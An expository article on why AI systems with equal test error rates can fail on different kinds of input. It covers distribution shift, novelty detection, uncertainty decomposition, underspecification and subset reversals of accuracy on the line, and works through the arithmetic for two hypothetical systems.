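# Choosing between AI systems that fail on different kinds of input

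## Average risk, regions of input and the mix met in use

People who buy, deploy or license AI systems usually compare them by error rate, the share of test cases each system gets wrong. This is an average, so it does not show which kinds of input cause the errors. Two programs that look for tumours in scans can have error rates that match to two decimal places and still fail on different scans. One often misses faint tumours, although its training data included thousands of them. The other reads faint tumours well but fails on images from a make of scanner that nobody used to build or test it. A hospital that sees many early cases on its old scanner should want the second program, and a hospital about to replace its scanners should probably want the first, but neither can tell this from the error rates. The choice is even harder for a regulator who licenses a product for many sites, or for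 the operator of a general-purpose chatbot, because neither knows in advance what mix of cases the system will receive.

Only marginal differences separate many of the leading language models on public leaderboards, according to *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026). The study kept the test questions the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer puts before a user's question. Models with similar average accuracy differed a good deal in how steady their scores were. Across all the models tested, the least steady model's score varied about four times as much as the steadiest one's. The study bears only indirectly on the hospital's problem because it didn't vary the kinds of question, but it suggests that models with tied averages may still differ in other ways.

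### Terms

The *input space* of a system is the set of all inputs it could receive, such as every possible scan, road scene or typed message. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad the system's output is on a given input. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, which makes the average loss the error rate. The *test distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in the data evaluators use. The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind occurs once the system is in use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the deployment distribution and the distribution of the test or training data.

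Test prompts often differ from what users ask by design. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes many test prompts as coming from a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", because evaluators pick prompts that are likely to make a model fail. Such prompts are useful for finding faults but are a poor guide to how often users will meet them. Even without this selection, a test score can mean two things. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that common ways of reporting results can conflate the two. Neither figure is the accuracy that users will experience, unless the benchmark resembles what they ask.

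A *failure region* is a describable part of the input space where the system's error rate is well above its average. Researchers in medical imaging also call it an error slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a slice as a coherent subset of the data whose members share an attribute, such as the angle of the image or the patient's demographic group, and on which a classifier does much worse than on other inputs with the same correct label. If a program often fails on side-on images, a hospital can stop using it for those images, but without a shared attribute the hospital would not know which images to exclude.

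How uneven a system's performance looks depends on how one groups the cases. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups that an algorithm discovered in the data. Some of that wider range may arise because the share of positive cases in the discovered groups varied from 8% to 61%.

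### Average risk as a weighted sum

Suppose that a set of regions covers the whole input space without overlapping. *Average risk*, the expected loss per input, is then a sum over the regions:

average risk = sum of (share of inputs in the region) × (error rate in the region)

If p is the share of inputs in each region and e is the system's error rate there, the average risk is R = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ. The regions must not overlap, or the sum would count some errors twice. Error slices often do overlap, since one image can be both side-on and from an elderly patient. Because the shares depend on where the system is used, the same system can have quite different average risks in two places.

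Reliability engineers have long treated ordinary software this way. They call the shares an operational profile, meaning an estimate of how people will use the program. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the idea to machine learning, reasoning that reliability depends on what users do as well as on the software. They measure the probability of misclassification per random input, with inputs drawn as they would arrive in operation. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) divides a square input space into 250 × 250 cells, estimates the chance of an error in each cell and weights it by the cell's share in operation. Such a grid suits inputs made of two numbers, but scans and text have far too many dimensions for one, so evaluators there have to settle for a few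 broad regions.

The sum is exact for error rates and for any other loss that adds up input by input, but not for some popular scores. Macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes, is a non-linear function of the error counts. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) points out that macro-F1 on two regions together is not the weighted average of its values on each.

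Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a limit on how far average risk can move when only the regions' shares of the input change. The limit is the size of the shift multiplied by the gap between the system's highest and lowest regional error rates. (Moving 8% of all inputs from one region to another counts as a shift of 8%.) It is zero for a system with the same error rate everywhere and rises as the worst region gets worse. The gap can be large. In their simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, two majority groups made up 90% of the training examples. On a test with equal numbers from all four groups, accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% on the worst group.

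### System A and System B

Two hypothetical systems face the same test. Of the test inputs, 90% are routine, 8% are familiar but hard, and 2% are novel. Familiar but hard inputs are of a kind well represented in training and testing, on which errors are still common. Novel inputs are of a kind absent or nearly absent from both training and testing.

| Region | Share of test inputs | A's error rate | B's error rate | A's errors per 10,000 inputs | B's errors per 10,000 inputs |
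|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 | 9 |
| Familiar but hard | 8% | 10% | 2.5% | 80 | 20 |
| Novel | 2% | 5% | 35% | 10 | 70 |
| All | 100% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 99 | 99 |

On this mix, the two systems have exactly the same average risk. Most of A's errors fall on hard inputs of a familiar kind, while most of B's fall on the 2% of inputs that are novel.

Now let the novel share vary and call it w. Keep the hard share at 8%, so that routine inputs make up the remaining 0.92 − w. The average risks become:

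A: 0.001 × (0.92 − w) + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.05w = 0.00892 + 0.049w

B: 0.001 × (0.92 − w) + 0.025 × 0.08 + 0.35w = 0.00292 + 0.349w

Both error rates are straight lines in w, the share of novel inputs, and B's is about seven times as steep. They cross where 0.006 = 0.3w, which gives w = 2%, the test mix. Below 2%, B is better. With no novel inputs, it errs on about 0.3% of inputs and A on about 0.9%. Above 2%, A is better, and its lead grows quickly. At w = 10%, A errs on about 1.4% of inputs and B on about 3.8%.

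The limit that Kim and colleagues prove explains why B's risk rises more steeply than A's. When novel inputs increase from 2% to 10%, 8% of all inputs move from the routine region to the novel one. These are B's best and worst regions, so its risk rises by the most the limit allows, 0.08 × 0.349, or 2.8 percentage points. A's risk rises by only 0.4 points because its worst region, the familiar-but-hard one, has not grown.

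The 2% threshold also holds only if 8% of inputs are hard. Because the two systems are equally good on routine inputs, A's risk minus B's is 0.075 × (hard share) − 0.30 × (novel share). The systems tie when hard inputs are four times as common as novel ones. At a clinic where 20% of cases were hard, B would have the lower average risk until novel cases passed 5%.

These figures are all error rates, which measure harm only when every error does the same damage. If an error on a novel input did three times as much damage as any other error, B would be the worse system even on the test mix.

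### How the mix moves in practice

Records of chatbot use show that the mix can change within months. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of all usage to more than 70%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) shows that use of Claude.ai became less concentrated. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Neither record includes error rates, so we can't tell from them whether average risk also changed.

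Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, come closer to that. They trained small language models on real prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an otherwise identical one whose training prompts matched the test. Across 192 such pairs, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users. The loss rate measures how often an answer was worse, not how much worse it was. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the systems that most people use.

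In one large deployment, the mix of inputs changed only moderately between neighbouring releases. Williams and colleagues replayed recorded conversations from one ChatGPT model with its successor to predict how often the successor would misbehave after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, but most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the real product. With a perfect set-up, changes in what users wrote would still have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold. The researchers add that new applications, world events and seasons can all change the mix further.

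A rare input can also become common within hours. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a backlog of requests delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo had designed for dark signals, and its procedure had coped with smaller outages, but it had not prepared for such a large share of signals to be dark.

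The mix can also depend on which system people are using. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%, so the newer model is never worse on either kind. But its routine drafts are more often excellent, and users who get an excellent draft go on to try something difficult. In the second round, 80 of the newer model's 90 requests are difficult, compared with 10 of the older model's 90. Over both rounds the older model succeeds 86.65% of the time and the newer one 81.1%. A buyer who compared only those totals in a live trial would pick the worse model. Similarly, A and B may face different values of w once each is in use, so differences between their records from different sites may be due to the sites rather than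 the systems.

The arithmetic for A and B also assumes that error rates within each region stay the same when the shares change, which may not be true. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives an example from breast imaging, where radiologists grade findings on the BI-RADS scale. Category 3 means probably benign and 4A means a low suspicion of cancer. Suppose a model comes from a setting where these categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10, and a clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 uses it unchanged. For the same image findings, the risk the model should report rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, and the more likely category changes from 3 to 4A. A region defined by how the images look therefore has a different error rate at the new clinic, although the images look the same. Error rates within regions stay the same only if the regions separate the cases that differ in this way, and the recorded data may not allow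 that.

### What the example leaves undecided

A buyer who knew w could choose B below 2% and A above it. Without knowing w, the buyer could go by a best guess about the mix, guard against the worst mix that seems possible, or limit how much worse the choice could turn out than its alternative. These rules can lead to different choices. Someone whose best guess is 1% would take B, while someone who wants protection in case w reaches 10% would take A.

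A is strong where B is weak, so using both might let the buyer catch errors that either would make alone. That depends on how often they fail on the same input, and on whether anyone can tell which output is right when the two differ.

Both decisions need error rates by region, which a buyer seldom has. A test of 1,000 inputs with the mix above would contain only 20 novel ones, on which we would expect one error from A and seven from B. The method of comparison can also affect which system looks better in a region, as it may have in weather forecasting. AI models now often beat physics-based ones on aggregate skill, but several studies had found the physics-based models better on record-breaking extremes, which looks much like a choice between B and A. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts that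 give probabilities for a range of outcomes and found the AI models ahead on heat extremes, including records, in every part of the world they examined. They argue that many of the weaknesses in earlier reports came from comparing single-value forecasts that aimed at different quantities.

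## What makes an input familiar but hard, and what makes it novel

A table like the one for A and B requires sorting the inputs into regions first. The definitions of "familiar but hard" and "novel" both rest on the word "kind", and researchers disagree about what makes two inputs the same kind. An input can also be novel and still easy, because "hard" describes how often a system errs, while "novel" describes the data its builders had. System A, for example, gets 95% of its novel inputs right.

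### Why familiar inputs can be hard

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. If 30% of patients whose scans look a certain way have cancer, a program that is given only the scan and must answer yes or no will be wrong about at least 30% of these patients, however many scans it learns from. Only other information, such as a blood test, could lower that error rate.

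In other cases, the input has a correct answer but the model isn't capable enough to find it. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked training examples by how well language models learned them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, examples near the limit of its ability had correct labels but required complex calculations or languages such as Japanese and Filipino. Examples that were easy for small models were usually easy for larger ones too, so a buyer can hope that a more capable model will handle some of these hard inputs.

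How difficult people find an input is a poor guide to whether it is familiar but hard, or novel, for an AI system. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) measures human difficulty by how often annotators disagree about the right label. They may disagree because a text is complicated, ambiguous or lacks context, or because their tastes differ, so disagreement doesn't prove that the text itself allows more than one answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that images people find difficult aren't necessarily difficult for neural networks.

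A record of errors does not show what caused each one. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found that hard images and wrongly labelled ones both produce high losses and low confidence, so a team that cleans its data by those signs may throw out the hard images too. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) distinguishes some kinds of difficulty by recording how deep into a network a prediction settles, once with the image in the training set and once without. Some difficult images resembled two classes, while others were corrupted or showed a rare sub-class. Whether a rare sub-class is familiar or nearly novel depends on how broadly the kind of input is defined. For example, a photograph of an unusual bird is familiar if the kind is "birds" but nearly novel if the kind is that species.

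### Rarity depends on the description

An input can be novel because few training inputs lie near it, because it falls outside their range, because it combines familiar parts in a new way, or because the right answer for such inputs has changed.

Novelty is easiest to define mathematically as having few neighbours in the training data. A density model estimates how densely the training data cover each part of the input space, and inputs in sparse parts count as novel. But *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that expressing the same data in another form, without losing information, can change which of two points looks rarer. Suppose the diameters of lesions in a training set are spread evenly between 1 and 10 mm. Lesions of 2 mm and 9 mm are then equally common per millimetre of diameter, but the 9 mm lesions are about 20 times rarer per cubic millimetre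 of volume.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors should measure how likely an input is to come from some other source compared with the familiar one, rather than its density. In the paper's example, familiar inputs cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, although an input of 2 is much more likely to be novel. The ratio of the two likelihoods would give the right answer in any units, but calculating it requires already knowing what novel inputs look like.

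### Whether models interpolate or extrapolate

When there are few variables, a clear test of whether an input is novel is whether it falls outside the range of the training data. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a model that recommends treatment for a patient older than everyone in its training set. For several variables at once, the usual test is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on those outside.

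*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that testing whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data fails for images. An input is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and high-dimensional data has a great many directions. The paper cites a theorem that, for points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion points. An ImageNet photograph in the study has 150,528 dimensions, and the training set has about a million photographs.

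The convex hull test still fails when the images are compressed first. Balestriero and colleagues kept a random few of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to describe each image. The share of ImageNet test images inside the hull was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Practically every test image is therefore an extrapolation, including the many that networks classify correctly, so a deployer cannot use the hull to identify novel inputs. Distance from the hull may be more useful. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that real test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random points do.

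New combinations of familiar parts are often less novel than they look. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests in which a model predicted the properties of a group of materials left out of its training. When every compound containing a given element was left out, a neural network still scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for 85% of the elements. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were among the exceptions. The paper also found that 92% of compounds with five or more elements lay in regions that simpler compounds already covered well. Other researchers had presented success on these compounds, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models.

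Li, Rubungo and colleagues judged coverage by flattening each model's description of the materials onto a two-dimensional map. Such maps can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight other methods of flattening data, and all of them lost the difference between inside and outside the hull. Here, though, the errors did follow the map. When the researchers left oxygen out of the training data, 87% of oxygen compounds fell outside the covered regions. The model scored close to 0 on those compounds and above 0.9 on some of the others. Adding more data of the familiar kind did not help outside the covered regions, and in one hydrogen test, going from 10,000 to a million training examples raised the average error fivefold.

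### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. *JUCAL* (2026) defines *aleatoric* uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every answer, and *epistemic* uncertainty as ignorance of those probabilities, which should shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty seems to correspond to hard inputs and epistemic uncertainty to novel ones, though the match may not be exact.

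A common way to measure both is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble:

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of each copy + disagreement between copies

If two copies both give a scan a 50% chance of showing cancer, all the uncertainty is in the first term, and researchers read it as aleatoric. If one copy gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the average is again 50%, but all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement, and researchers read it as epistemic. If both copies give the same wrong answer with 100% probability, the total measured uncertainty is zero.

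Hard and novel inputs correspond only loosely to irreducible and reducible uncertainty. An input may be hard because the model is too small, in which case a better model would remove the uncertainty. Even what counts as noise depends on what someone has chosen to measure and model. *JUCAL* notes that recording extra features can reduce noise, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) recommends stating which resource would reduce an uncertainty, such as more data or more features, before calling it reducible.

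Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes how a model can stay uncertain about novel inputs however much ordinary data it sees. Suppose every training input is of type 0 and is labelled by its own coin toss, while one hidden coin toss sets the label of every type 1 input. The model's uncertainty about type 1 comes entirely from ignorance, and a single labelled type 1 input would remove it, but no amount of type 0 data reduces it. If type 1 inputs occasionally appear in the ordinary data, the amount of data needed to learn about them is inversely proportional to their share. A kind that makes up one input in 100,000 will therefore stay almost unknown after 10,000 ordinary samples. A developer has to collect data on such inputs from somewhere else.

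| Why the system errs | What would reduce the errors | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| The input leaves the answer open | Measuring something else about the case | Aleatoric |
| The model is too limited | A more capable model | Epistemic |
| Training data hold too few examples of this kind | More of the same data | Epistemic |
| Training data hold no examples of this kind | Data from a different source | Epistemic, although more of the same data does not help |

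The usual measurements do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well either. *Position* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected novel inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. Young proves that, under some kinds of training, the copies in an ensemble come to agree completely even though epistemic uncertainty remains. Under other kinds of training, their disagreement reflects only the random numbers they started from.

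### How novelty detectors work, and how often they fail

A novelty detector gives each input a score and flags those beyond a threshold. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence and flag an input when even the most likely label has a low probability. Others measure how far the classifier's internal description of the input lies from those of the training examples. A third group uses density models. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) presents a detector that combines confidence with the internal description. The detector calculates how much an input would add to the variety of each class's training examples, and gives most weight to the classes that the classifier rates most likely.

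Pasarkar and Dieng tested their detector for novel images with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. Averaged over three networks trained on ImageNet, it had the best overall result of the 12 detectors they compared. It still passed 76% of the images in the novel set most like the familiar data, 13% in the easiest set, and 39% on average over five sets. A detector that used only the network's confidence passed 60% on average.

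In the test mix for A and B, 200 of every 10,000 inputs are novel. A detector with that threshold would flag about 490 of the other 9,800. It would catch about 48 of the novel inputs if they were as hard to spot as those in the hardest set, and about 174 if they were like those in the easiest. In either case, most of its flags would be false alarms.

Li, Lu and colleagues explain why confidence works so poorly at detecting novel inputs. It reflects which of the known labels fits best, not whether any of them fits, so a program trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Confidence can also be low on inputs that are hard but familiar, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. When confidence-based detectors had to separate these photographs from novel images, they ranked the novel one as more unusual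 only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring epistemic uncertainty did not fix this, and it detected novelty less well as the amount of familiar data grew. Training a network to give low confidence on examples of novel images improved detection on most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

Detectors can do even worse on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 of them. On tissue slides from other types of tumour, 23 ranked a novel image as more unusual than a familiar one between 52% and 66% of the time. The other detector scored 92%, largely by detecting changes such as a different scanner, and did much worse when only the type of cell had changed. In another test, a classifier of surgical instruments was 79% confident on average when it labelled familiar images as graspers,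 and 94% confident when it gave that label to images from robotic surgery, which it had never seen. The ranking of detectors on everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images, so a hospital cannot pick one from a general leaderboard.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated one and found that it typically missed more than 7% of a classifier's errors when the novel images belonged to new classes, and more when the images were altered or adversarially attacked. For System B, a perfect detector would flag the inputs behind 70 of its 99 errors, along with 130 inputs that B gets right. For System A, it would flag the inputs behind only 10 of its 99 errors, along with 190 that A gets right. A hospital that planned to pass flagged scans to a radiologist would therefore gain much more from the detector with System B.

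Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge detectors by whether they catch errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to do this, using labelled cases in which an object detector did or did not work safely, so that the monitor can ignore harmless novelty. The method needs examples of failure, which are scarce for inputs that nobody has seen.

### Cases that test the definitions

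Some inputs look odd but are easy. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no clear point on this scale where images stop being familiar. A detector that rejected every image at a factor of 2 would discard four correct answers for each error it prevented.

The right answer for an ordinary-looking input can also change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion and becomes slang for something good. A review containing that word may still be well within the training data by density, range and combination of words. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the change, so the deployer needs newly labelled cases. The breast-imaging clinic has a similar problem, because the same findings carried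 a higher risk there than in the model's original setting.

The same input may be novel to one system and familiar to another. In the materials tests, most models received each element as a set of properties, such as its group in the periodic table, so they could relate a hidden element to similar ones. A language model that read text descriptions received only the element's name, which may be why it was the worst model on most of the hidden elements despite doing well on ordinary tests. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in what a system can observe and in the system's internal state.

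Outsiders may be unable to tell which inputs are novel to a commercial chatbot. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that this is hard to determine for models trained on huge amounts of text. To get a clean test, the study's plan was to train a small model from scratch on stories without spelling mistakes and then introduce misspellings.

Every definition based on the data has trouble with deliberate attacks. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. The altered image looks familiar, but it has no natural frequency because the attacker decides how often to send it. An attacker who could only choose between regions would send system B novel inputs, on which it errs 35% of the time, and system A familiar but hard inputs, on which it errs 10% of the time. An attacker who could search for individual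 failures would cause higher error rates in both systems. Deliberate attacks therefore need their own region, which a deployer cannot weight by past frequency.

### A definition that a deployer can use

Guérin and colleagues suggest an unambiguous definition, in which a set of inputs is out of distribution for a model if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a chosen threshold. This works for raising an alarm but not for choosing between A and B, because with a threshold of 92%, A's familiar-but-hard inputs and B's novel ones would both count as out of distribution, even though their shares can change independently.

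Counting cases is more practical. The deployer lists attributes that are known before the system answers, such as the make of scanner, the patient's age band or the language of a request. An input is novel to a system if its combination of values appears in fewer than a stated number of the system's training and test cases. Forecasters who study record-breaking weather use this type of definition, with "beyond anything on record" as the attribute. Any other combination is familiar but hard if the system's measured error rate on it is well above the system's average. If the vendor keeps the training data secret, the deployer can count only test cases, so "novel" then means untested.

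The list of attributes needs checking against errors, as Li, Rubungo and colleagues checked their map. If error rates are no higher where there are few cases, the list probably contains the wrong attributes. The list will also miss some failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the network has not detected the features that output should depend on.

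A buyer comparing two vendors' systems needs the same list of attributes for both but separate counts for each. The table for A and B has a single novel region because both invented systems lack the same kinds of input in their training data. Real products rarely share training data, so a buyer may need three regions, for inputs novel to both systems, only to the first, and only to the second.

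## Why equal test scores can hide different failures

When two systems have the same test score, a buyer will usually conclude that they will be equally good in use. This conclusion needs three assumptions in addition to the scores:

- The test is large enough to show that the systems have the same average risk on the test distribution.
- The deployment distribution matches the test distribution, or any difference between them changes both systems' average risk by the same amount.
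- Average risk covers everything that matters to the buyer.

A bigger test can make the comparison precise enough. If each system makes 10 errors on its own random sample of 1,000 inputs, their true error rates could still plausibly differ by about 0.9 percentage points, which is almost as large as the measured rate of 1%. If each makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, the plausible difference shrinks to about 0.3 points. The assumption that only average risk matters is often false because some errors do more damage than others, but a buyer who just wants fewer errors can accept it.

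Even that buyer can't assume that the inputs in deployment will match the test, because they seldom do. When they differ, the conclusion holds only if both systems' performance changes by the same amount. But System B gets worse much faster than System A as novel inputs become more common, a difference that their equal test scores don't show.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why such ties are common. A training pipeline here means the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including the final test. A pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

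Suppose a program rates the cancer risk of a scan as a × (roughness of the lesion's edge) + b × (its brightness), and the two measurements happen to be equal in every training and test scan. Any weights that satisfy a + b = 1 then give identical ratings on all of those scans. Now a hospital buys a scanner that makes every image 2 units brighter. The ratings rise by 2b, so a program that uses only the edge (b = 0) is unaffected, while one that uses only brightness (b = 1) rates every patient 2 units too high. More scans from the old scanners would not have revealed this difference. A deep network has millions of weights or more, which gives it far more ways to fit the same data.

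Arbitrary choices then settle which of these models a developer gets. One such choice is the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, a network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such choices, which left the ordinary test score unchanged. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some stress tests compare scores between groups of cases, some use data from a changed source, such as a different instrument, and some alter a single input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The researchers used production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records, and in each application, models with matching test scores got different stress test results.

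If the training data were wrong for the task, we would expect all the models to get worse in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks help predict the diagnosis, so a model has to use them to get the best possible score on that data, and every well-trained copy would have the same fault on unmarked skin. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without the fault could score just as well. The test can't pick out that model, but a developer may be able to remove the fault without losing test accuracy.

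Stress test results apply only to the model that was tested. If a vendor retrains the model and its score stays the same, the new version may still fail on different kinds of input than the old one, so a hospital would need to repeat its checks.

### Accuracy on the line

The best reason to trust test scores anyway is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, which Miller and colleagues described in 2021. Models that score better on data like their training data usually score better on other data too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmarks for distribution shift frequently show this pattern. Many researchers have taken it to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature, like the ink marks, that raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers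 it elsewhere. If shortcuts were common, the models that relied on them most should score better than others on familiar data and worse on new data.

The definition uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to stretch out differences between accuracies near 100%. It converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. Let t be a model's converted accuracy on familiar data and u its converted accuracy on new data. Accuracy is on the line if there are numbers a and ε such that, for every model,

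|t − a × u| ≤ ε

When a is positive and ε is small, all the models lie close to one rising line.

This is a good argument for choosing a model with a clearly higher test score, but it helps less when two models tie. Two models with the same t can lie on opposite sides of the line, and their values of u can differ by as much as 2ε/a. For example, if a = 2 and ε = 0.3, two models that both score 97.7% on familiar data could each have any accuracy between about 80% and 87% on new data.

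### Subsets that reverse the ranking

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line often appears only because researchers average over a mixed set of new data. To test this, they developed a method called OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), which works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data held back for testing.
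2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a fixed number of new examples so that the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the chosen examples is as low as possible.
4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the choice.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps, with a penalty if they don't add up to the intended number of examples.

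The largest reversal involved 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise whether an image showed any abnormal finding. The models were then tested on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Over all of these images, the correlation between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new ones was 0.86, a strong case of accuracy on the line. Over a subset of 55,000 images, more than three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so the models that did best at the familiar hospitals tended to do worst. In particular, better models did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area.

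Both correlations can be true because the remaining 23% of images had a large effect on the average. A model that is 2 points less accurate than another on the subset has to be about 7 points more accurate on the rest to have higher overall accuracy.

The other tasks had smaller reversals. The table gives the largest subset in each on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Task and source of the new data | Models trained | New examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
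|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, one new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, a different new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
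| Wildlife, another camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

### Whether the selection exaggerates the effect

OODSelect searches for the examples that most contradict the usual pattern, so it would find some reversal even in noise. Among tens of thousands of images, weaker models will always get some right by luck. Checking the reversal on separate models guards against this, since that luck should not carry over to them. The reversal on chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear when the separate models also came from different families of network design.

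The reversed subsets were not just difficult or badly labelled examples. On the examples that most models got wrong, the correlation was close to zero. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples farthest from the training data, but this did not reproduce the reversals. A detector that flags inputs unlike the training data would therefore probably not have found the reversed subsets.

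The images themselves had no such check, because the researchers chose the subset and measured the reversal on the same images. A stronger test would use new patients from the same hospital system, but it would require knowing which of them belong to the subset. Recorded attributes such as sex, race and the presence of medical devices differed between the subset and the full data, but these attributes don't define the subset. For the photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what the chosen images had in common and got inconsistent answers. Most of these subsets are therefore not yet failure regions that a deployer could act on.

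The shares in the table are also the largest that a deliberate search could find, and a deployer is unlikely to meet exactly those examples. A hospital that received the full mix of 71,433 X-rays would still have been right to choose by test score. A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size, so the "worst" models on a subset may be only slightly worse than the others.

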